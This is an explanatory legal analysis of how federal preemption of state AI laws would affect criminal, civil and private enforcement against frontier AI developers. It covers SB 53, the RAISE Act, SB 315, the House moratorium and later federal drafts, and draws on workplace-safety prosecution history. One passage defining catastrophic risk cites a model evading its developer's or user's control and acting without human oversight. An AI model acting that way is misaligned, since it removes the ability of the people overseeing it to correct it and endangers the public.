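# Would Criminal Law Become the Main Route for Holding AI Developers Accountable?

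## How are AI developers held to account today, and what would preemption change?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate artificial intelligence, but exempted any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from the budget bill, and it never became law, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison of federal and state proposals by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

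The ban is gone, but the question its exemption raised remains. If Congress one day preempts state AI rules but leaves state criminal law in place, would prosecution become the main way to hold AI developers to account? The question mainly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. State laws usually identify them by the computing power they use and the revenue they earn.

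The "main route" could be the one that produces the most cases, the one that imposes the largest sanctions, or the one that most influences what companies do, and the answer may depend on which is meant. Private plaintiffs might file hundreds of suits in the time a prosecutor takes to bring one case, and that one case might still cost the company more. Criminal law could also have a strong influence that court records barely show, because an executive who fears prison might order more safety testing even if no prosecutor ever files a charge.

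### Three kinds of enforcement

If a trucking firm skips its brake inspections and one of its trucks kills a pedestrian, a local prosecutor can charge the firm, or a manager, with a crime such as manslaughter. A transport regulator or the state attorney general (the state's chief law officer) can seek a fine for the missed inspections. The pedestrian's family can sue for compensation. These cases can all follow from the same accident, but they differ in what the accuser must prove and what the firm could lose.

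| | Criminal prosecution | Civil penalty | Private lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | A federal, state or local prosecutor | An agency or an attorney general | The injured person |
| What they must prove | The forbidden act and, usually, a guilty state of mind | A breach of the rule | Typically a breach of a legal duty that caused harm |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Usually more likely than not | Usually more likely than not |
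| What follows | Conviction, fines, prison for individuals | A fine or a court order, with no conviction | Damages or a court order |

Lawyers call the "more likely than not" standard a preponderance of the evidence. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a safety statute for frontier developers, uses both civil standards in one provision. An employee who sues over retaliation must show by a preponderance that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

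Prosecution is often less final than the table suggests. Prosecutors frequently settle with companies through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they drop the charges if the company pays and meets set conditions. Private parties can sue for negligence, but they generally can't sue over the breach of a particular statute unless it grants a "private right of action", which legislatures often withhold.

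The guilty state of mind in the table's first column is called mens rea. Many US criminal codes borrow four levels of it from the Model Penal Code, a template completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A driver who hits a cyclist could be at any of the four levels. If he steers at her because he wants to hit her, he acts with purpose. If he only wants to get past but is practically certain that he will hit her, he acts with knowledge. If he knows that his brakes are failing and drives through town anyway, he is reckless, because he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If he doesn't know that his brakes are failing because he missed a warning light that any careful driver would have seen, he is negligent, and a criminal court would ask whether his lapse was gross. Some offences, such as speeding, require no particular state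 of mind.

Civil penalties mostly turn on none of this. A developer that files a safety report late is late whatever its managers were thinking.

### The state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar statutes aimed at frontier developers. All three cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to a state office, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds that an incident puts someone in imminent danger of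 death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or its compliance with the framework, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The drafters used terms from criminal law to describe what a model might do, but they chose civil penalties for developers that fail to do what the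 law requires.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
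| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Criminal penalty for breaking a safety duty | None | None | None |

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and its requirements took effect the following January, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the entire original text. Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It goes furthest of the three, requiring large developers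 to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard because these companies release their models nationwide.

The penalties are small, and both states reduced them from earlier versions. New York's first version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before its bill passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For a company at the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading laboratories it is a far smaller share. An attorney general could try to raise the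 total by counting several violations in one course of conduct.

The penalties also cover a narrow range of conduct. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework or, in Illinois, skipping the audit, but not for causing harm in itself. If a model contributed to 60 deaths and its developer had followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time, these penalties would not apply. They also do not apply to smaller frontier developers, although those companies must report incidents and refrain from misleading statements. In New York and Illinois, an agency can also impose a minor penalty itself, after a hearing, of $1,000 for each day that a large developer operates without a current ownership and contact filing.

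Private citizens have little part in enforcing these laws. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the New York statute both rule out a private right of action, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. The exception is employees, who can sue in California and Illinois if a developer punishes them for reporting danger or a breach of the law.

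Illinois's scheme also creates criminal liability, but indirectly, through the state's Whistleblower Act. A closing section of SB 315, in the Illinois General Assembly's Senate-passed text, extends that Act's protection to people who report violations of the new law. *IL SB0315* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, shows that the House then passed the bill 110 to 0 without amendment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* confirms that any violation of the Whistleblower Act is a Class A misdemeanor, which carries a jail term of under a year. The Act's definition of an employer includes people who act for the company in dealing with its staff, so a manager could be the defendant. An Illinois laboratory that fired an engineer for disclosing a missing safety report could therefore be prosecuted for the firing, but face only a civil penalty for the missing report.

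All three statutes leave older law in place, because each adds its duties to those under other law. Much of that older law is generally applicable, meaning it does not single out AI. It includes homicide and fraud statutes, consumer protection law, civil rights law and negligence law. State attorneys general were using it before any of the frontier statutes existed. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) describes a settlement between the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, and a generative AI health-care company he had accused of deceptive claims. The company gave assurances about clear disclosure to consumers. In January 2025, California's attorney general published advice on how existing state laws apply to AI, and New Jersey's issued guidance that the state's ban on discrimination covers automated decision tools.

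### What preemption would change

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law, which is called preemption. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two analysts who favoured limits on state AI rules, classes the House ban as express preemption, meaning that the statute itself specifies which state laws it displaces. Conflict preemption needs no such wording. If a federal statute ordered developers to keep a certain kind of incident secret and New York ordered them to report it, no company could obey both, and New York's rule would give way. Federal law can also override a state rule that obstructs Congress's goals, or one in a field that Congress meant to regulate alone. When the text is unclear, courts may presume that Congress did not mean to override a state's traditional powers over health and safety, though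 Frazier and Thierer note that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express clauses.

California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. All three states also let a state office designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that meets the designated standard then satisfies the state's reporting rule. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

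A savings clause lists the state laws that a preempting statute leaves in force. The House ban's savings clause spared, among others, state laws whose main purpose is to remove legal obstacles to AI and rules that treat AI and comparable non-AI systems alike. It also exempted provisions with criminal penalties, an example of a criminal carve-out. Frazier and Thierer's list of the exceptions, last updated twelve days after the House vote, omits the criminal exemption, which may be a sign that it drew little notice at the time.

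No federal statute preempting state AI law was in force in early December 2026, so any account of what prosecutors would do under one is hypothetical. Congress has legislated on AI without displacing state law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and Brookings notes that it has no preemption clause. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois statute in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far" been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported.

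A savings clause creates no law, so its effect depends on what laws the states have. If the House ban had taken effect, the safety duties in California, New York and Illinois would have become unenforceable, because breaking them carries only civil penalties and the exception for criminal law would not have covered them. There is a good argument that Illinois's retaliation offence would have survived, along with ordinary homicide and fraud law. Frazier and Thierer count unfair-practices law, civil rights law, product-defect law and common-law suits among the remedies that the ban would have left alone, so attorneys general and private plaintiffs could have brought cases as well as prosecutors.

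Congress could also replace state rules with federal ones. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from 2026, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would replace them with federal duties much like the states' own, set fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, and let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions.

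## Which federal proposals would spare criminal law, and what exactly would survive?

A savings clause can spare state laws based on whether breaking them is a crime, or on whether they apply to everyone and do not single out AI. The House ban of May 2025 used both tests. The main federal drafts of 2026 kept only the test of general application.

A murder statute would survive whether a clause spares laws that carry criminal penalties or laws that apply generally. The choice between the two matters mostly for crimes that legislators write with AI in mind. If a state made it a misdemeanour for an AI developer to hide a safety incident, that law would survive the first kind of clause but not the second.

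### The House ban and its criminal exemption

Section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, a budget bill, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce (text reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, 2025). It defined an AI system broadly, as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. Hung's (2026) law-journal article on the clause devotes a section to ambiguities about which systems it covers.

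Because the ban covered only enforcement, states could still have passed AI laws but not enforced them until 2035. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, notes that the ban was not traditional preemption but would have had much the same practical effect. It contrasts the ban with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred only state taxes on internet access.

The version that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved in mid-May had no criminal exemption. The Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the House floor, added one shortly before the vote (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. In the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an Energy and Commerce spokesperson said the change followed talks with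 consumer protection groups and was meant to let states keep enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material and to keep criminal penalties for AI abuses at full strength.

Those reasons mainly concern people who misuse AI, but the exemption would also have covered crimes aimed at developers. It spared "any provision of a law or regulation", though only "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". It set no minimum penalty, so a misdemeanour with a $500 fine would have qualified as well as a felony.

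The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the ban, listed state rules on deepfakes in political campaigns among the laws at risk. With the exemption in place, a state that punished offenders with jail could have kept its rule, while a state with the same rule but a civil fine could have lost it.

### What would have happened to civil penalties

Many statutes enforce a single duty with both civil and criminal penalties. Suppose a state requires developers to report safety incidents, lets its attorney general seek a $1 million civil penalty for any failure to report, and makes a knowing failure a misdemeanour. Whether the House exemption would have preserved only the misdemeanour or the civil penalty as well depends on the phrase "to the extent that", which can be read in three ways.

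Under the reading most generous to states, the whole duty survives. Breaking it can be a crime, and the exemption protects the enforcement of a "provision" rather than of a penalty, so the attorney general could seek a civil penalty even from a company that merely forgot to file. Under the least generous reading, only prosecutions survive. This reading matches the committee's wish to protect criminal penalties, and it would stop a state from preserving an entire civil scheme by adding a token crime. Under an intermediate reading, the state could enforce the duty by prosecution or civil penalty against knowing failures but not careless ones, because only knowing failures carry a criminal penalty.

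The intermediate reading fits the words best. "To the extent that" has to limit something, which counts against saving the whole duty. The words after it describe violations rather than ways of enforcing the law, which counts against saving prosecutions alone. No court has had to choose between the readings, because the ban never took effect, but the choice would have affected the standard of proof. Under the intermediate reading, an attorney general could have punished a knowing failure on the lower civil standard. If only prosecutions survived, the state would have had to prove every case beyond reasonable doubt.

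Illinois's whistleblower rule allows both criminal charges against an employer and a lawsuit by the worker. If Congress enacted the House wording and courts read it to spare only criminal prosecutions, a prosecutor could still charge a laboratory that fired an engineer for speaking up, but the engineer might lose her right to sue.

### Whether general laws would have survived the House ban

Supporters of the ban said it left general laws alone. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that states would "be free" to apply laws against fraud and deception that did not target AI, the IAPP reported. The text referred to requirements under a "generally applicable law" that treats AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. The law firm Goodwin predicted in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) that there would be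 wide disputes, and probably lawsuits, about which state laws that phrase covered.

A bigger problem is that the passage about general laws was one of three conditions joined by "and", so a state law had to meet all three to survive. Its primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI or speeding its adoption. It could impose no substantive requirement on AI unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable systems alike. It could charge no fee or bond beyond set limits. Product liability law was not written to help AI spread, so on a literal reading it would have failed the first condition, however evenly it treated AI and other products.

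A state could have answered that a general product liability law does not "regulate" AI, so the ban did not cover it. Courts might well have agreed, particularly given what Obernolte had told the hearing. But the list of forbidden requirements included "civil liability", and an AI company facing a large damages claim would have had every reason to argue that the ban applied. A prosecutor would not have faced that argument, because the criminal exemption was separate from the three conditions. Read literally, H.R. 1 comes closer than the other federal texts to leaving criminal law as the only secure state remedy.

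### The Senate text and the executive order

The Senate Commerce Committee's own version, released on June 5, 2025, dropped the criminal exemption and changed how the ban worked. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025), a paper from the committee's senior Democrat, describes a ten-year ban as a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet infrastructure. Only states that took the money would have risked losing their AI-specific crimes along with their civil rules.

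The link to federal money also helped the ban comply with the Byrd Rule. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but the rule lets senators strike provisions unrelated to the budget. On June 21 the Senate's parliamentarian found that the revised ban could stay, according to Tech Policy Press' legislative tracker, *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the period to five years and protected state laws such as those on child safety and people's voices and likenesses, so long as they put no undue burden on AI. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and the Senate removed the ban.

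Republicans in Congress tried again on November 20, 2025, to pass a federal ban on state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Nobody had published the wording when *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) discussed the attempt four days later. That month, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a ban, and the attempt failed.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes its aim as a minimally burdensome national standard and argues that displacing state laws will still take a bipartisan deal. An executive order cannot displace those laws by itself, so this one told officials to draft a proposal for Congress. It instructed them not to propose displacing state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or the state's own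 use of AI, but it did not list criminal law separately. In March 2026, the White House released a legislative framework recommending that states keep their general laws but lose the power to penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan text, a 269-page discussion draft, on June 4, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Section 121 would bar states for three years from establishing, keeping or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

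Section 121 has no exemption based on penalties, so it would override a state felony for training a model in a forbidden way just as it would a civil fine. According to *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm McGuireWoods, the draft spares general law, common-law remedies (those developed by judges, such as negligence suits) and state law on what happens when a model is deployed or afterwards. The draft's own criminal provisions concern fraud and the impersonation of officials, not safety. For example, it would double the maximum fine for several federal fraud offences to $2 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

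Dean Ball, a policy writer, was among those who had already worked out this design. His draft statute lists criminal law among the general laws that states would keep, along with contract, civil rights and consumer protection law. Under this approach, most criminal law would survive because it is general, but a crime written for AI developers would not be protected just because it is part of criminal law.

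The number of state laws preempted would depend on how courts read "specifically regulating". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase. He expects courts to look at what a law does rather than what it is called, so a law that a company can obey only by changing how it trains models would probably be preempted. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court considered a ban in California's Penal Code on selling meat from certain pigs. The Court held that the ban was preempted, despite its criminal penalty, because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved to the federal government.

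*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, from the newsletter Out of Control, disputes how much would fall under such a test. In the draft, a "model" is only the set of numerical weights that training produces, and "development" covers what a developer does to those weights before deployment, including testing them against safety thresholds. Most state AI laws instead regulate the chatbots, hiring tools and other products that companies build around a model. A chatbot operator can usually obey a child-safety law with filters, account settings and human review, without retraining the model.

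The two sides disagree over the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Bullock thinks section 121 would almost certainly displace it. Out of Control answers that Texas regulates systems rather than models, and that the state's attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed. A coalition of state legislators shares Bullock's worry and wrote that the draft would override measures on models trained on child abuse content, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

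The definitions support the newsletter's reading on chatbots and other products. Bullock's argument is stronger where a company could comply with a state law only by retraining its model, because the Court rejected that kind of indirect command in the meat case. Prosecutors would lose less than the letter suggests. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime under general law, so a company that knowingly collected it to train a model could face charges whatever happened to the AI-specific rules.

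### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, also negotiated with Trahan, which has a narrower preemption clause. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risk, having outsiders audit or verify a developer's safety work, and reporting safety incidents (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Unlike the earlier draft's ban, this one has no expiry date.

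California could argue that the word "new" excludes SB 53, because a law already in force imposes nothing new. But the sponsors clearly meant the clause to cover SB 53, since the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists it with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets.

The savings clause mentions criminal law once, in letting states use "consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal, or privacy laws" to regulate people who use or deploy AI. States could do so only if they placed no substantive obligations on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release models. Separate exemptions cover general laws, the protection of minors, and state governments' own use of AI. A state could therefore prosecute someone who used a chatbot to run a fraud, but it could not make it a crime for a developer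 to fail to report an incident.

The list of three subjects leaves a gap, however. Suppose that a state made it a crime to release a model while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it would help someone build a biological weapon. The ban would not cover that law, or a civil version of it, because neither would require disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A company would point out that the savings clause does not protect rules about releasing models, but a law needs that protection only if the ban covers it. The company's better argument would be that the state law obstructs the federal scheme. The bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model by emergency order, makes wilful violation of an order a crime, and allows no other federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. That last rule helps the state because it binds only federal officials.

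By September 17, 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would displace state AI laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. In these respects, it resembles the FRONTIER Act.

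*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft is also meant to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argues that this would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

A state might still be able to punish a reckless release with a fine or a prison sentence, even though it could not stop one, because neither penalty is a suspension. Prosecution would then matter more, but only after the harm that a suspension could have prevented. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, so the published text is a poor guide to what the company will eventually propose.

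### The dispute over "generally applicable"

All these drafts leave general law in place, but lawyers disagree about what makes a law general. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds agreement only on the basic definition. SB 53 does not meet that definition because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies. In less clear cases, he writes, four specialists might give four different answers.

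Tennessee's ELVIS Act is one of Bullock's hard cases. The statute protects musicians against unauthorized copies of their voices, whatever technology makes the copy, but Tennessee passed it in 2024 because AI had made convincing copies easy. A court that looked only at the wording would call the law general, but one that considered the legislature's purpose might not. Bullock also raises older laws that were not written for AI but burden it more than other technologies.

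If courts consider only a statute's wording, a state can regulate AI freely by not mentioning it, much as California tried to regulate slaughterhouses through a sales ban. But if courts consider purpose or effect, a company can challenge an ordinary statute by showing that legislators had chatbots in mind or that the statute falls hardest on its industry. Existing cases give courts little help, and Bullock expects different courts to reach different conclusions.

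The drafts also word the exemption differently. The House ban would have exempted laws that treat AI the same way as other systems that do comparable things, and there is a good argument that the ELVIS Act does so. The FRONTIER Act exempts general laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". The word "target" leaves room for argument about a law's purpose, but a law aimed at people who copy voices rather than companies that build models should be exempt.

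Most criminal statutes do not single out AI, because murder, manslaughter and fraud were crimes long before computers existed. But if a state legislature amended its manslaughter statute to cover deaths caused by "an autonomous software agent", a developer charged under the new wording could argue that it does single out AI. That argument would have failed under the House exemption, because manslaughter carries a criminal penalty whether or not the statute mentions software.

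### Five state laws under three federal texts

The table shows how the House ban, the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would affect five kinds of state law. The transparency rule is modelled on SB 53.

| State law | House ban (H.R. 1, section 43201(c)) | Great American AI Act draft (section 121) | FRONTIER Act (section 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide statute | Survives: it carries a criminal penalty | Survives: it is general law | Survives: it is general law |
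| Crime of publishing intimate deepfakes | Survives: it carries a criminal penalty | Survives: it governs use after deployment | Survives: it governs users, not developers |
| Transparency rule with a civil penalty | Falls | Very probably falls | Falls |
| Same rule with a misdemeanour added | Prosecution survives; the civil penalty is in doubt | Very probably falls | Falls |
| Product liability suit | Probably survives, though the wording leaves room for dispute | Survives: common-law remedies are exempt | Survives: it is general law |

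Adding a misdemeanour to the transparency rule changes the result only under the House ban. Under section 121, a state could argue that a report due on the day of release governs deployment rather than development, but a criminal penalty would not strengthen that argument. Bullock and Out of Control disagree about much else in the draft, but both expect it to reach the state frontier safety laws.

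The deepfake row covers a law that punishes the person who publishes the image. If a state also punished companies for training models that can produce such images, the Great American AI Act draft would probably displace that provision, because the provision would regulate what developers do to a model before release. The FRONTIER Act would probably spare it, since intimate images are unrelated to the catastrophic risks that define the act's three subjects.

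The proposals also differ in what would replace the lost transparency rule. The FRONTIER Act has its own disclosure duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could opt in to enforce them. California's attorney general would lose SB 53 but could sue the same companies over similar failures, for potentially larger sums. The House ban offered no replacement, so if it had become law, the obvious way for a state to keep a reporting duty for AI developers would have been to make breaking that duty a crime.

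## What happened in other industries when federal law displaced state rules but spared some?

Congress has often displaced state law while sparing part of it. Four such statutes have been in force long enough to show whether state legislators rewrote their laws to fit the exception, and whether much enforcement followed. The statutes on workplace safety and online platforms spared some criminal law. Those on hiring and guns spared other kinds of state law, but they show how far a state can stretch an exception when it has a reason to.

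| Field | State law displaced | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety (1970) | Safety standards on any subject that a federal standard covers, unless the federal government has approved the state's own plan | General criminal law, as the courts have read the statute |
| Hiring of unauthorized workers (1986) | Civil and criminal sanctions on employers | "Licensing and similar laws" |
| Firearms (2005) | Most civil suits against gun companies over crimes committed with their products | Suits over a knowing breach of a statute on selling or marketing guns |
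| Online platforms (1996) | Most civil and criminal liability for what users post | Federal criminal law and, since 2018, some state crimes related to sex trafficking |

### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act) created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency that writes safety standards, inspects workplaces and fines employers that break the standards. Section 18 of the Act lets a state regulate a subject covered by a federal standard only if federal officials have approved the state's plan. The section does not mention homicide or assault. When state prosecutors began to charge employers over deaths and injuries at work, the employers argued that section 18 barred the charges.

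The leading case came from Illinois, which had no approved plan. Prosecutors in Cook County charged Chicago Magnet Wire, a company that coated wire with chemicals, and five of its officers and managers with aggravated battery and reckless conduct. The indictments alleged that they had injured 42 employees by exposing them to poisonous substances in an overheated, badly ventilated plant without proper safety equipment. The trial judge dismissed the charges as preempted, and an appeals court agreed.

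The defendants made a serious argument that criminal law, by deterring dangerous conduct, sets a standard of care just as a safety regulation does. On that view, a state that prosecutes an unsafe employer is in effect enforcing a safety standard. They could also point to a Labor Department regulation interpreting section 18 to bar state courts from addressing any safety issue covered by a federal standard.

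The Illinois Supreme Court's *People v. Chicago Magnet Wire Corp* (1989) rejected the argument and revived the charges. The court reasoned that Section 18 refers only to the development and enforcement of "standards", while criminal law also punishes wrongdoers because they deserve it. Criminal law applies to everyone, whereas OSHA's rules cover specific workplace hazards. OSHA can also usually penalize a violation without proving anyone's state of mind, but these prosecutors had to prove that the defendants recognized the risk and went ahead anyway. The charges therefore placed no new duty on employers and added a sanction for conduct that federal law already forbade.

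Two other parts of the decision matter for AI. The court noted that the OSH Act's criminal penalties were minor, with a maximum of six months in prison for a wilful violation that killed a worker and no criminal penalty for one that caused serious injury. It thought it unreasonable to suppose that Congress meant these penalties to be the only punishment available. The court also read the Act as setting a nationwide minimum. Congress had worried that states would weaken their safety rules to compete for business, and harsher state punishment of employers did not raise that concern.

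Other state courts soon agreed. In *People v. Hegedus* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed a manslaughter case against a supervisor whose employee had died of carbon monoxide poisoning in a company van. The court relied on the presumption that federal law does not override a state's traditional powers.

The New York case concerned a Brooklyn thermometer factory whose owners hid from federal inspectors an operation that reclaimed mercury from broken thermometers. A jury convicted the company and its managers, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, ruling that federal law preempted the prosecution. An appeals court reinstated the verdict, and the state's highest court affirmed, holding that the Act does not bar a state from prosecuting employers for crimes committed in the workplace (Wachtler, 1990, *People v. Pymm*).

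In Texas, a company and its president pleaded no contest to criminally negligent homicide after a trench collapsed and killed two employees. In *Sabine Consol., Inc. v. State* (1991), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that the OSH Act displaces state workplace safety laws but not a homicide charge.

The US Supreme Court never ruled on these prosecutions, but it decided a closely related question in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992). Illinois had required hazardous waste workers to hold a state licence, and it argued that the licences protected the public as well as the workers. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the OSH Act preempted the licensing laws because they directly and substantially regulated worker safety, even if they also served another purpose. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion distinguished laws of general applicability, such as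 traffic and fire safety rules, which treat workers simply as members of the public. Those laws would generally survive if they did not conflict with a federal standard.

Manslaughter fits that description well. A crime written for AI developers would be less likely to survive federal preemption, because it would resemble the Illinois licensing laws more than the fire code. Its defenders also couldn't use the best argument in the Chicago case, that the prosecution added a punishment without adding a duty.

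State prosecutors had won their legal argument, but they brought few cases. *New Workplace Health and Safety Crimes Database Offers Picture of State-Level Violations* (Center for Progressive Reform, 2017) announced a think tank's catalogue of 75 incidents in 16 states that had led to criminal charges. Some predate the 1970 Act; Monforton (2017) notes that the catalogue goes back to the owners of the Triangle shirtwaist factory, where a fire killed 146 people in 1911. The catalogue surely misses some cases, because the researcher who built it had to search court records and news stories. Even so, an earlier manual from the Center for Progressive Reform found that only a few prosecutors in a handful of states had actively pursued employers, though with remarkable success.

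Federal prosecutors, who enforce the Act's own narrow crimes, have done little more. The same manual counted 88 federal cases between 1970 and 2013, and an article in the National Law Review counted 115 prosecutions over worker deaths by 2022. ASSP's *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the U.S.* (2024) reports that 137 cases have been referred for prosecution since 1970, citing a report by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. Barab (2024), in *Death on the Job*, gives 137 as the number of cases prosecuted, but the count of 115 suggests that "referred" is correct. Either way, the average is between two and three cases a year.

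Civil violations outnumber criminal referrals by tens of thousands to one in a typical year. OSHA carried out 30,273 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, 909 of them after a death or a catastrophe. OSHA Weekly (2026), a blog, counts 116,558 violations in that year's enforcement data, which appear to include inspections by state agencies.

The median federal civil penalty for a worker's death was $14,063, according to Barab. These small fines did not push prosecutors to act.

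Environmental law suggests why the OSH Act has produced so few criminal cases. The Environmental Protection Agency opened 199 criminal cases in 2023, ASSP reports, more than the OSH Act had produced in half a century. Environmental statutes make it a felony to endanger someone knowingly, whether or not anyone dies. The OSH Act's main crime requires both a wilful violation and a death, and is still only a misdemeanour. OSHA also cannot bring the charge itself and has to persuade the Justice Department to take the case. How often prosecutors act seems to depend much more on how the crime is defined and who investigates it than on the strength of civil remedies.

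Political priorities also affect criminal enforcement. The AFL-CIO's 2026 report, as summarized by Common Dreams, found that the current administration had made no criminal referrals under the OSH Act.

State legislators had little reason to write new crimes, because homicide and assault were already in their codes, but some raised the penalties. New York capped corporate felony fines at $10,000 until Carlos' Law, named after a construction worker who died in a trench, raised them for crimes that kill or seriously injure employees. More prosecutors have also taken an interest recently. *How district attorneys and state attorneys general are fighting workplace abuses*, from EPI, a think tank that studies labour, describes a growing number of criminal cases in a field that labour departments and class actions used to dominate.

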